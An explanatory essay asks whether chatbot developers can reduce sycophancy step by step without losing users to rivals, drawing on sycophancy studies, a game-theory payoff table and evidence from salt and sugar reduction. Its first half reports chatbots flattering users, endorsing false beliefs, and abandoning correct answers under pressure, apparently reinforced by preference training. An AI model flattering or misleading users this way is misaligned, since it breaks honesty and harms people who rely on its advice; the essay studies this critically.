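# Can AI developers reduce flattery gradually without losing users to more agreeable rivals?

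## What flattery in chatbots is and why a competitor might gain from it

A chatbot flatters when it agrees with or praises a user more than the facts warrant. AI researchers call this sycophancy. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to produce replies from huge amounts of text. Flattery is common in these models. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, and that users who discussed a quarrel with a flattering model became less willing to make amends.

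Chatbot developers compete for the same users, so one that cuts flattery may lose some of them to a rival that does not. Developers might avoid this by reducing flattery a little at a time, as British food makers did with salt, and perhaps by all doing so together.

### Praise, agreement and warmth

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is putting all his savings into his cousin's new café, which he says is safe because cafés hardly ever fail. The chatbot replies, "You have a real head for business. You're right that cafés rarely fail, and going all in is a smart move. I'm so glad you told me about this." The chatbot praises his business sense, agrees with his false claim that cafés rarely fail, and approves of the risky decision to invest everything. The last sentence of the reply is only warm. A reply without flattery could keep that sentence, then point out that many new cafés close within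 a few years and ask what he would live on if this one did.

Agreeing with a user is not wrong in itself. If the man had written that cafés often fail, the chatbot should have agreed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count only inappropriate agreement, where the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance. A reply can also flatter by contradicting the user. Cheng and colleagues give the example of someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told that they did what was right for them.

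Researchers disagree about which chatbot behaviours count as flattery. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, while language that conveyed deference scored 0.21, close to neutral. A model's ranking can also depend on which behaviour is tested. Of the models covered, Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic on a benchmark that tests whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, but as the least sycophantic on one that looks at validation in personal advice. A developer can therefore correctly report a cut in flattery on one measure while users who come for personal advice see no change.

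Developers can apparently reduce one part of flattery without much effect on the others by adjusting a model's internal activity. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared this activity on replies with and without a given behaviour, then added or subtracted the average difference while the model generated new text. Changing praise barely affected agreement, and changing false agreement barely affected warranted agreement. Ordinary training is less precise. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to give warmer responses. Error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the models more often validated users' false beliefs. So warmth and flattery are separable, but training a model to be warmer may also make it more flattering.

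Users do not value all the parts of flattery equally either. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) splits perceived flattery into facets and reports that people associate excitement, but not obsequiousness, with good qualities in a chatbot. A developer might therefore lose very few users by reducing grovelling, but could lose more if it also removed the enthusiasm.

### How training produces it

To build a chatbot, developers first train a model to predict the next word in a vast body of text (pretraining), then train it further on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning). They usually do preference training next. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two or more answers to the same question and pick the one they like best. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give high scores to the kinds of answer people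 pick. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well.

A small bias at the start of this process can grow. Take invented numbers, and suppose that people choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 60% of the time. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

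where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. A 60% preference gives the agreeing answer a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of the next step, in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Here β stands for how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. If the model began by agreeing 20% of the time, a β of 1 would bring that to 27%, and a β of 5 to 65%.

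Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on answers to questions in which the user held a mistaken belief. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the mistake. When they then picked the highest-scoring of several candidate answers, flattery rose on those questions and fell on the rest. They also derive a penalty on agreement with false beliefs that is just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. A developer can set this kind of penalty at any strength, as a gradual reduction would require, but it depends on a reliable detector of unwarranted agreement.

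The finding that human preferences reward flattery comes mainly from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found flattery in all of them. When challenged, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. They then analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared, labelling each pair on 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy. A match with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

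The same study suggests that what replaces the flattery matters a good deal. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive flattering answer above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions tested. The flattering answer usually lost to a correction that explained the mistake, although it still won almost half the time on the hardest misconceptions.

Preference training became the standard explanation for flattery, and 88.7% of experts in the survey by Ye and colleagues agreed that it is the primary cause. Newer measurements put that in doubt. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three flattery tests on three small open models whose makers publish a copy from each stage of training. After fine-tuning on example conversations, but before any preference training, the models already had at least 92% of their final flattery score. Preference training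 raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Sharma and colleagues had themselves noticed flattery before reinforcement learning began. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that models deferred to claims in the question straight after pretraining, while the tendency to drop a correct answer because the user objected appeared mostly in later training.

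These results come from small open models, so they do not rule out preference training as a cause of flattery in commercial products. When OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025, it explained that "we focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The most likely explanation is that the earlier training stages produce most of the flattery and that careless use of feedback can add a lot more. For the question of competition, this means that a chatbot's flattery does not prove that its users asked for it.

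People show a modest preference for agreeable answers in three public datasets of human choices that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often widest where agreement was appropriate. The exception that should worry developers is in Chatbot Arena, the closest of the three to a real market, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions. The gap there reached 23.4 points when the user's claim was a mistaken one about morals or relationships.

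### What a competitor might gain

Cheng and colleagues warn that developers have few incentives to curb flattery because it drives engagement. In their experiments, participants rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. In *The Age of AI Flattery*, Rozado compares AI companies' position to that of social media platforms, which learned to show people whatever kept them on the platform.

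The problem can be modeled as a game in which two developers, A and B, each decide whether to keep flattery at its present level or cut it. Suppose a cut is worth 1 to the developer that makes it, through fewer harmed users, lawsuits and bad headlines, but if only one developer cuts, it loses users worth 2 to its rival. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, relative to the present, when both flatter.

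| | B keeps flattery | B cuts flattery |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps flattery** | 0, 0 | +2, −1 |
| **A cuts flattery** | −1, +2 | +1, +1 |

A does better by keeping flattery whether B keeps it (0 rather than −1) or cuts it (2 rather than 1). The same is true for B, so both keep flattering and get 0, although each would get 1 if both cut it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The usual solutions are an enforceable agreement, a law, or repeated dealings in which each side can respond to what the other does.

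Every number in the table is an assumption. The benefit of 1 assumes that the harm from flattery eventually hurts the company too. Bad advice about a marriage may never affect its finances, and if the benefit were zero, developers would not want to cut flattery even together, and would do so only under outside pressure. The loss of 2 matters even more, because if it were 0.5, a developer that cut flattery alone would still gain 0.5 and coordination would be unnecessary. The case for joint action therefore depends on the claim that a developer acting alone would lose more from defection, the movement of users to the more flattering rival, than it would gain from the cut.

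Evidence on that loss is mixed. Ye and colleagues surveyed experts, 74.5% of whom thought that users prefer flattering responses. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, found instead that trust in a chatbot and its perceived competence rose with the amount of validation up to a point and then fell. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found slightly lower demand for a chatbot they had made more flattering than usual. Existing products may already be near the bliss point, the level of flattery people like best. That would protect a developer from rivals who flatter more. Reducing flattery would still make people like the chatbot less, but the first small reductions should have little effect because liking changes slowly near its peak.

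The table also treats the cut as a single, all-or-nothing decision, whereas developers release new models every few months and can watch what the others do. It assumes that users can leave easily, though some would lose years of saved conversations. It also assumes that users know what the rival offers, and many do. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied posts on a large ChatGPT forum and found users who compared ChatGPT's answers with those of Claude or Gemini to detect flattery. The praise irritated some users, while others, often isolated or unwell, sought out the affirmation, so a cut could attract the first group but drive away the second.

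### Why food is a useful comparison

Flattery in chatbots poses a problem similar to salt in food. Salt makes food taste better at once, while the damage it does to blood pressure takes years to matter, and a shopper who finds one loaf bland can buy another. A flattering reply also pleases the user now, with any harm coming later, and the user can easily switch to a rival's app. Food makers have faced this problem for decades and, unlike most AI developers, have left records of what they changed and what happened to sales.

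The comparison with salt in bread has limits. A baker can weigh salt in grams, but different tests of flattery rank models differently. Every buyer also gets the same loaf, while a single chatbot can flatter some users more than others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found, across 14 models, that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. Users can also adjust the flattery themselves by telling a chatbot to be harsher or kinder, much as they might add salt at the table.

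Whether gradual cuts could work for chatbots depends on four questions. The first is whether users notice small cuts. If they don't, a developer can take a first step alone while losing almost no users, whatever its rivals do. The second is whether users' preferences adapt, so that the level of flattery they like best falls along with the product's. If preferences don't adapt, ten small cuts will eventually leave users as far from what they like as one large cut would.

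Users may notice a change and complain about it for weeks without leaving, and the loss in the table occurs only if they leave. The outcome also depends on whether rivals reduce flattery too. If they don't, each small step widens the gap between the products, until a user who tries both can see within a minute a difference that nobody noticed from one month to the next.

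## Trials of gradual salt and sweetness reduction

Food researchers have tested whether people notice small cuts in salt and sweetness, and whether their taste adapts to them. Customers who don't notice the cuts may still prefer a rival's saltier bread when they try it, unless their taste has adapted, in which case they may find it too salty.

### How small a step goes unnoticed

The just-noticeable difference is the smallest change that people can reliably detect. For tastes, it is a roughly constant percentage of the starting level. The Institute of Medicine's *Strategies to Reduce Sodium Intake in the United States* (2010) puts it at about 10% for pure solutions. By that figure, a baker whose bread has 1.2 g of salt per 100 g could remove almost 0.12 g at once without people reliably noticing. The next cut would have to be slightly smaller because the starting level would be lower. Halving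 the salt this way takes fourteen cuts of 5% or eight of 9%.

One specialist suggested to the committee that the figure for real foods was nearer 20%, since other flavours make a change in one ingredient harder to notice. But a speaker at the committee's public workshop reported that cuts well below 10% had clearly spoiled the taste of some foods. Salt also makes soup seem thicker, hides bitterness and rounds out other flavours, and people may notice the loss of one of these effects before they notice less saltiness. Similarly, chatbot users might overlook slightly less praise but notice at once that the replies had become shorter or stiffer.

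Researchers at the Royal North Shore Hospital in Sydney tested gradual salt reduction in bread in a trial published in 2003. For six weeks, 110 volunteers from the hospital staff ate either ordinary bread or bread that lost 5% of its original sodium each week, without knowing which they had. The reduced-salt bread went from 780 mg of sodium per 100 g to 585 mg, a quarter less, according to *Detection of 12.5% and 25% Salt Reduction in Bread* (McMahon, Clarke and colleagues, 2016). Each of the five cuts removed 39 mg, and even the last took away only about 6% of the sodium still in the bread, well under the 10% threshold.

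The volunteers who ate the changing bread were no more likely to report a difference from one week to the next than those whose bread stayed the same, and they liked it just as much. Their ratings of its saltiness did fall compared with the control group's, so the cuts added up to a difference they could taste.

That is encouraging, but it does not show that anyone's taste had adapted. The bread was very salty to begin with. Even after the reduction, it was saltier than the average Australian loaf ten years later, which had 415 mg of sodium per 100 g in 2013. The volunteers may have been getting more salt than they needed to enjoy their bread. Similarly, a developer whose chatbot flatters more than its users like could easily make a first cut in flattery.

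The Institute of Medicine committee cited the Sydney trial but warned that all bread sellers would have to reduce salt together, or customers would notice the difference between loaves and prefer the saltier one. McMahon and colleagues tested this directly in a remote Indigenous community in northern Australia. They gave each person three pieces of bread, two alike and one different, and asked them to pick the odd one out. Someone who cannot taste a difference will guess right a third of the time. With white bread that had 25% less salt, 19 of 62 people picked correctly, compared with about 21 expected from guessing. With reduced-salt wholemeal bread, 25 of 72 did, compared with 24 expected from guessing. People also liked the reduced-salt breads as much as the standard ones.

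A baker could apparently make a cut of that size without rivals doing the same, even if customers could taste the old and new loaves side by side. But the test was too small to rule out a sensitive minority. When the white bread had only 12.5% less salt, 26 of the 62 chose correctly, as expected if about one person in eight could taste the difference and the rest guessed. Such users could matter a good deal to a chatbot developer if they are vocal, even if they are rare, because they can tell everyone else.

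### Eating breakfast and judging bread

Dieuwerke Bolhuis and colleagues made much larger cuts in a 2011 Dutch trial. According to Medical Xpress' *Bread with 50% less salt is just as appetizing*, 116 people chose their breakfast from a buffet every weekday for four weeks without knowing what the study was about. One group had ordinary bread throughout. The other two had bread with less salt each week, down to half the usual amount by the third week and a third by the fourth. The researchers added salt substitutes to one of these groups' bread to make up for the lost taste.

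All three groups ate equal amounts of bread until the salt had fallen by half. In the last week, the group without substitutes ate somewhat less, but the group with substitutes did not. People did not compensate with saltier fillings. Both groups with reduced bread took in 0.6 to 0.7 g less salt at breakfast than the control group.

These steps were far above the just-noticeable difference, since even three equal cuts would have to be about 21% each to halve the salt. Yet most participants did not notice that the bread had changed. The differences were clear when the researchers asked people to judge the plain breads for taste and saltiness. Whether people notice a change evidently depends on what they are doing, and someone eating a ham sandwich is not looking for a change in the bread.

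A French trial with 646 adults found a similar gap between how people rate food at home and in a test. The participants took home a chicken noodle soup with the usual amount of salt, 22% less or 32% less, and ate it twice a week for five weeks. At home they liked all three soups equally. At a test centre, where they tasted small cups of all three, they preferred the regular soup both before and after the five weeks. Some may have added salt at home, which the researchers deliberately did not check. Even so, the result suggests that a side-by-side test can overstate how much people will mind less salt in daily life. Similarly, a vote between two chatbot answers on a screen may exaggerate how many users a developer would lose by reducing flattery.

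Jaenke and colleagues reviewed 50 studies in *Consumer acceptance of reformulated food products* (2017) and found that makers could remove about 40% of the salt in bread and 70% in processed meat without a statistically significant loss of acceptability. The estimate for bread was a drop of 0.27 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 0.62 to a rise of 0.08, so a modest loss is quite possible. McMahon and colleagues note that larger cuts in bread did make people like it less. *Biotechnology-Enabled Food Reformulation for Prevention of Metabolic Syndrome* reports that the acceptability of cheese fell at smaller reductions.

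Some of those 50 studies replaced the salt with something else, as the Dutch trial did. Chatbot developers can likewise replace flattery, for example with corrections that explain the mistake, which usually beat flattery in the tests by Sharma and colleagues. Developers could therefore cut flattery further if they also made answers more useful.

### Telling people about the cut

In the Sydney and Dutch trials, people did not know that their bread was changing. An Australian experiment tested the effect of telling people about a salt reduction on the packet. Fifty people tasted soups with the usual amount of salt, 15% less or 30% less. The packets had either no health label, a heart charity's approval logo or the words "Now reduced in salt, great taste".

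The reduced-salt label changed how people rated the same soup, though not always for the worse. Regular soup scored 3.9 out of 9 with the label and 4.5 without it. Soup with 15% less salt scored 5.5 with the label and 4.4 without it, perhaps because people had expected it to be worse. For soup with 30% less salt, the label had no clear effect on liking.

The reduced-salt label had a more consistent effect on behaviour. The researchers gave everyone a salt shaker after the first taste, and for all three soups, more people added salt when the packet had the label. When the labelled soup contained 30% less salt, those who added salt ended up with 8% more than the regular soup contained. Fewer people added salt when the packet had the approval logo instead, which did not mention salt.

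Labels do not always have such effects. In the French trial, half of the participants had packets with the words "same great taste, less salt and more herbs", and they liked the soup as much as the others did. Still, the Australian result suggests a risk for a chatbot developer that announces a cut in flattery. Some users will look for the change, find it, and tell the chatbot to be nicer, and they may ask for more praise than they had before. Describing what has improved may be safer than describing what is missing, although there is little evidence for this.

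### Whether people come to like less salt

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the saltiness people like best, their bliss point, is 100, and a baker lowers the bread's saltiness by 5 a month until it reaches 50. If the bliss point stays at 100, the bread ends up 50 below it, however small the steps. If the bliss point instead closes half the gap each month, the bread is always less than 10 below it. With the same adaptation, a single cut to 50 would put the bread 50 below the bliss point at first and still about 6 below it three months later. Adaptation therefore makes deep cuts possible, and small steps spare people most of the discomfort.

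The bliss point for salt moves when people eat less of it. In *Long-term reduction in dietary sodium alters the taste of salt* (1982), Bertino, Beauchamp and Engelman followed young adults who kept to a low-sodium diet for five months. The dieters came to prefer less salty soup and crackers, while a control group on its normal diet did not. The Institute of Medicine committee says that the diet cut total sodium by 30 to 50% and that the new preference took two to three months to develop. It also notes that the study was very small, although a later one with many more people had very similar results.

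Blais and colleagues measured the size of the shift in *Effect of dietary sodium restriction on taste responses to sodium chloride* (1986). They asked people on low-sodium diets to salt a cream soup to their liking at intervals over a year. People brought the soup to 0.72% salt at the start, but by week 24 they brought it to 0.33%, a fall of more than half. The amounts they added were similar after 13, 24 and 52 weeks, which suggests that their preferences had settled by about three months.

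The committee also cites several studies in which people who had got used to less salt found food with the previous amount too salty. If the same happened with flattery, users who had stayed through the first few months might find a more flattering rival's chatbot cloying, and the developer would have little to fear from it. But the committee also reports that people strongly disliked the low-salt food at first. Volunteers in a diet study have agreed to put up with that, whereas customers can leave in the first week. Preferences can also move back up. In a later study, Bertino and colleagues put people on a saltier diet, and the participants came to like more salt.

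The diets in these studies lowered salt in nearly everything people ate, but a single company can change only its own products. The committee did not know whether reducing salt in bread or soup alone would shift anyone's taste. In the French soup trial it did not, at least within five weeks. People's ratings at the test centre were much the same whichever soup they had been eating at home.

*Impact of salt reduction interventions on salt taste sensitivity and liking* (2021), by Riis, Bjørnsbo and colleagues, reports a longer trial. For four months, 89 Danish families received ordinary bread, bread with gradually less salt, or the reduced-salt bread together with dietary counselling. At the end, the families who had counselling liked bread with a third of the normal salt significantly more than the control group, which had received ordinary bread. The difference between the families who received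 only the reduced-salt bread and the control group was close to significant (p = 0.055). Part of the gap arose because the control group had come to like the low-salt bread less, and the groups did not differ in their liking of bread with two thirds or all of the normal salt. Changing one product seems to shift preferences a little, and changing more of the diet seems to shift them further.

Developers have a reason to cut flattery together besides the risk of losing users. Many people use several chatbots, so if only one developer cuts flattery, its users may still get enough elsewhere to keep their preferences unchanged. A joint cut would change most of what they hear from chatbots, as a low-sodium diet changes most of what people eat.

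Access to a salt shaker may also hinder adaptation to less salty food. For *Failure to compensate decreased dietary sodium with increased table salt usage* (1987), Beauchamp, Bertino and Engelman fed eleven students all their meals at a research centre and cut the sodium in the food by about half for ten weeks. The students could add as much table salt as they liked, and did not know that the researchers were weighing the shakers. They replaced less than 20% of the missing sodium, but their taste for salt did not change.

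This result may be due to chance, since only eleven people took part. The students' food may also have tasted about as salty as before, because salt on the surface tastes stronger than the same amount mixed in. The committee interprets the evidence to mean that preferences shift because people taste less salt, whatever happens to the amount in their bodies. If so, the students had no less salty taste to get used to. A setting that let users turn flattery back up might keep them from leaving but, in the same way, prevent their preferences from changing.

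### Why sweetness may be different

Public health agencies have often assumed that people who eat fewer sweet things will come to like sweetness less. *The Sweet Tooth Trial* (Čad, Mars and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 180 Dutch adults. For six months the researchers supplied about half of each person's food. Sweet products made up 7% of the supplied items for one group, 35% for another and 80% for the third. They presented the trial as a study of food colour, taste and texture, and only 9% of the participants guessed its purpose.

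Before, during and after the six months, participants rated lemonade, custard and cake at five levels of sweetness, in both familiar flavours and unfamiliar ones, such as tamarind cake. The level of sweetness people liked did not change in any group. Once the deliveries stopped, all three groups went back to eating about as much sweet food as before, which also suggests that the diets had not changed what they enjoyed.

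Nestle (2026), in *Industry-funded study of the week*, criticised the trial because its funders included the American Beverage Association, the International Sweeteners Association, Cargill and Unilever. She thought these funders would prefer people not to worry about sugar. She added that sugar has calories and no nutrients, which is reason enough to eat less of it. That is a fair objection to the advice the researchers drew from their results, but it does not bear on whether tastes adapt.

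The paper describes several safeguards against industry influence. The Dutch government paid part of the cost, the companies could give only non-binding advice, and an independent committee of scientists had a binding say over the trial. The researchers had also registered their analysis plan. Čad told Wageningen University, in *Preference for sweet cannot be easily unlearned* (2025), that she had "expected preferences to shift". The industry funding is a reason for others to repeat the trial, but its main weaknesses are in its design and don't depend on bad faith.

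The groups' diets differed less than planned. The researchers wanted the low group to get 10 to 15% of its energy from sweet foods and the high group 40 to 45%, but the actual figures were 14% and 27%. The low group had started at about 20%, so it cut its sweet food by roughly 30%, which is at the bottom of the range for the salt diet of Bertino and colleagues. Čad and colleagues accept that a larger contrast might have improved their chances of finding an effect, but say they wanted to test what people could keep up in ordinary life. They also see the high group's failure to reach its target as a sign that people seek a certain amount of sweetness.

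The other weakness, which matters more for the comparison with chatbots, is that the trial changed how often people ate sweet things but not how sweet each product was. All the food came from an ordinary supermarket, so any biscuit eaten by someone in the low group was as sweet as usual. Gradual reformulation makes every biscuit slightly less sweet. A developer could likewise make a chatbot flatter less often or more mildly, and the trial is mainly evidence about flattering less often.

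Other studies had similar results to the trial, however. Čad and colleagues cite one by Mah and colleagues that did reduce the sweetness of a soft drink, and found after six months that people liked their favourite level of sweetness as much as before. Wise, Nattress and colleagues, in *Reduced dietary intake of simple sugars alters perceived sweet taste intensity* (2015), had people replace 40% of the energy they got from sugar for three months. Sweet foods came to taste sweeter to them, but they liked the same levels as before. When they could choose their own diet again, they quickly returned to their old sugar intake. Čad and colleagues know of only two longer studies that suggest a shift in preference, and both found it in solutions very similar to what the participants had been drinking. A change that narrow would not reduce people's liking for sweetness in general, but it might be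 enough for the maker of a single drink.

Beauchamp, who worked on both the early salt studies and the sugar study by Wise and colleagues, suggested in Today's Dietitian that "the factors that underlie liking for sugar and salt may differ", and that gradual cuts may not work as well for sugar. One possible reason is that babies like sweetness from birth, while newborns are indifferent to salt or reject it and begin to like it only at around four to six months. An inborn preference may be harder to change than one that depends more on what people are used to. This is a guess, since some researchers think liking for salt is partly inborn too.

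Users may or may not get used to less flattery, and the answer may depend on the kind of flattery. People wanted approval long before chatbots existed, and a few months of cooler replies are unlikely to change that. Opening lines that call every question brilliant are newer, and users may stop expecting them fairly soon. Trials of a less warm chatbot can test directly whether users get used to it. A developer that relied on the salt studies alone could cut flattery far below the level its users like, and those users might never adapt.

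## Britain's salt reduction programme

Britain's salt programme, which began in 2003, is closer to a competing chatbot developer's situation than any taste trial is, because shoppers, unlike trial volunteers, can switch to a rival's bread. Competing companies reduced the salt in most processed food over several years, and researchers recorded both what the companies changed and what people ate.

### How the targets worked

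Government, food companies and health campaigners had argued about salt since the 1970s. In the 1990s the government recommended cuts, then backed down when companies objected (Charlton, Webster and Kowal, *To Legislate or Not to Legislate?*, 2014). The Food Standards Agency, a government body, tried again in 2003.

The agency first worked out that processed food supplied about 80% of people's salt, people added 15% in the kitchen or at the table, and 5% occurred naturally in food. To bring the average intake from 9.5 g a day down to 6 g, food makers would have to cut the salt in their products by 40%, and people would have to add 40% less. That would leave about 4.6 g from processed food, 0.9 g added by hand and 0.5 g of natural salt. Cuts in one or two foods would not be enough, since even white bread, the largest single source, supplied only about a tenth of the total.

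In 2006 the agency published targets for 85 types of food in 30 categories, according to *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”* (Magnusson and Reeve, 2015). It set each target at a level that the less salty products in the category had already reached, which showed that the target was technically possible. In 2009 the agency issued tougher targets for 2012, after many large companies reported having already met those for 2010. Some targets were upper limits for every product in a category. Others were averages weighted by sales, which let a company keep one salty product if it cut the salt in others.

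Competitors also coordinated directly. Makers of bread and breakfast cereals agreed to work towards cutting salt by 10% a year for three years, which would reduce it by 27% in total. Makers of soups and sauces had a similar scheme. Charlton and colleagues explain that companies made their cuts at the same time so that customers who noticed a change in flavour would not switch brands.

At first the companies said nothing about the cuts, because they feared that shoppers would reject a product with less salt. Meanwhile, the agency ran a high-profile campaign against salt in general, featuring a slug called Sid. Within a year, the share of people who knew the recommended limit rose from 3% to 34%. Shoppers learned that salt was bad for them without seeing a reduced-salt label on their usual loaf. In the Australian soup experiment, such a label had led people to add salt.

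The targets were voluntary, but government and campaigners put pressure on companies to meet them. The agency put each company's commitments on its website and tracked the salt in processed foods in a database. A campaign group, Consensus Action on Salt and Health, published surveys of salty foods every month and named the worst brands in the press. The Department of Health also told companies that it might regulate if they did too little.

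The game between two developers described earlier helps to explain why this pressure mattered. A shared target does not remove the temptation to hold out. But suppose that bad publicity and the risk of a law lower the payoff for holding out by 1.5, and the other payoffs stay the same. Holding out while the rival cuts is then worth 0.5 instead of 2, less than the 1 from cutting too. Holding out when the rival also holds out is worth −1.5, less than the −1 from cutting alone. So each company does better by cutting, whatever its rival does. With these invented payoffs, any penalty above 1 is enough.

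### What happened to salt intake

Researchers estimate salt intake by measuring the sodium in people's urine over 24 hours, since most of the sodium they eat leaves the body that way. The estimate includes salt from every source, including restaurant meals and the salt shaker. By this measure, intake fell 15%, from 9.5 g a day in 2001 to about 8.1 g in 2011. The programme was running for about seven of those years. By 2010, most processed foods in supermarkets had 20 to 30% less salt than in 2003. Magnusson and Reeve report much larger cuts in some products, including 57% in breakfast cereals between 2004 and 2011.

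Later estimates disagree about how far intake fell. The official figures below are from Public Health England's *New PHE data on salt consumption levels* and, for 2018/19, from Action on Salt's *National Diet and Nutrition Survey*. The others are from a 2023 analysis by researchers at Queen Mary University of London.

| Year | Official surveys (g a day) | Queen Mary analysis (g a day) |
|---|---|---|
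| 2003 | | 9.38 |
| 2005/06 | 8.8 | |
| 2011 | 8.5 | |
| 2014 | 8.0 | 7.58 |
| 2018/19 | 8.4 | 8.39 |

Both series show a fall up to 2014, and neither comes near the goal of 6 g. But the surveys were small. The 2014 survey covered 689 adults and the next one, according to Public Health England, nearly 600. The later survey was designed to detect a fall of about 0.5 g, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

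### Where the reduction came from

People can take in less salt because companies change their recipes or because they choose different foods. To separate the two effects, *Contribution of reformulation, product renewal, and changes in consumer behavior* (Gressier, Sassi and Frost, 2021) used food diaries from 1,334 people in 2008/09 and 995 people in 2016/17. Over that time, the average sodium content of what people ate and drank fell by 17%, from 94.8 mg to 78.7 mg per 100 g.

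The effect of reformulation is the change that would have occurred if everyone had kept eating the same foods in the same amounts. In an invented example, two bakers each sell half of a town's bread, and both loaves contain 500 mg of sodium per 100 g. If one baker cuts this to 400 mg and no customers switch, the town's average falls to 450 mg. But if enough customers switch to raise the rival's share to 60%, the average falls only to 460 mg. In that case, reformulation contributes −50 mg and switching +10 mg.

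The same calculation for the British diet gives the following results.

| Source of the change | Sodium, mg per 100 g |
|---|---|
| Changed recipes | −12.0 |
| Products withdrawn or introduced | −2.5 |
| Changed choices | −1.6 |
| *of which: moves between categories of food* | −5.4 |
| *of which: moves within categories* | +2.5 |
| *of which: moves away from foods with reduced sodium* | +1.2 |
| **Total** | **−16.1** |

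Changed recipes account for about three-quarters of the fall. Product renewal also lowered the average sodium content because salty products were withdrawn, although new products raised it slightly. People's choices had little effect overall because some lowered the average and others raised it. People shifted towards less salty kinds of food and drank more, which lowered the average because most drinks contain very little sodium. But they also chose saltier items within categories and ate relatively less of the foods whose makers had cut the sodium. These last two effects offset 3.7 mg of the reduction, nearly a third of what the changed recipes had achieved.

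Most of those 3.7 mg may have come from table salt rather than from people switching to saltier rivals. Table salt is counted under sauces, soups and condiments, where changed choices added 5.7 mg, mainly because people recorded more table salt. For solid food alone, changed choices raised sodium by 3.2 mg per 100 g with table salt included and lowered it by 9.3 mg without it. The survey also grouped similar branded products together, so it could not detect a switch from one company's white loaf to another's.

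Purchase data can show such moves. Griffith, O'Connell and Smith had earlier used the same method on the groceries of 15,000 to 25,000 British households. Between 2005 and 2011, the salt content of the average shopping basket fell by 5.1%, according to *Product reformulation effective in reducing dietary salt intake*, a summary from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an economic research group. It would have fallen by 6.5% if shoppers had not switched towards saltier products, so switching cancelled about a fifth of the reduction that companies had made.

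Some of that switching had nothing to do with reformulation, as when a family bought more crisps and fewer apples. The researchers accept that reformulation may have caused part of it, because people like the taste of salt. Even if reformulation caused all the switching, about four-fifths of the reduction remained. That is reassuring for public health but less so for any one company, since neither study measured how many customers a company lost when it cut salt more than its rivals did.

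The average masks differences between social groups. Households in the two lowest groups bought more salt per person and moved more strongly towards saltier products than better-off households did. Similarly, a chatbot developer could lose a small share of users overall but a larger share of those who rely most on affirmation.

### Salt from the shaker

People may have added back some of the salt removed from their food, but how much is uncertain. The diaries show that sodium intake fell by 16%, equal to about 0.9 g of salt a day, while the urine surveys found no statistically significant change over nearly the same years. The diaries mostly left out table salt, which the urine tests include, so one explanation for the gap is that people added salt to make up for blander food.

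Gressier and colleagues think that people replaced at most part of the salt removed from their food, because urine tests on some of the diary keepers also showed a decline. But that decline was not statistically significant, and the tests ended in 2012/13. The survey did not ask about table salt, so the figures include only what people happened to mention. The share who said they cooked with salt was 50% at the start and 54% at the end, a difference that could be due to chance. Household surveys had found a steady fall in salt added at the table between 1997 and 2007, but that was before the first diaries. People probably replaced some of the salt, but the amount could be anywhere from very little to most of it.

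Chatbot developers could face a similar measurement problem. Tests of a new model usually use its default settings, but users can tell a chatbot to be more encouraging. A developer that tested only the defaults could report a large cut in flattery while many users still received nearly as much as before. It would need to test the replies users get with their own instructions included.

### Why progress slowed

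After the 2010 election, a new government moved nutrition policy from the Food Standards Agency to the Department of Health. In 2011 salt reduction became part of the Public Health Responsibility Deal, a partnership in which companies chose which pledges to sign, wrote their own plans and reported on their own progress. Companies held more seats on its governing bodies than either government or health groups.

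The Deal did not penalise companies that refused to join or missed a target. Magnusson and Reeve point out that such companies could free-ride on the others' efforts. In the game, the penalty had fallen to nearly zero, so holding out was profitable again. About 60% of manufacturers and retailers signed up to new targets for 2017 within a year of their announcement, but Unilever, Kellogg's and McDonald's did not. A company that signed therefore could not be sure that its largest rivals would make the same cuts.

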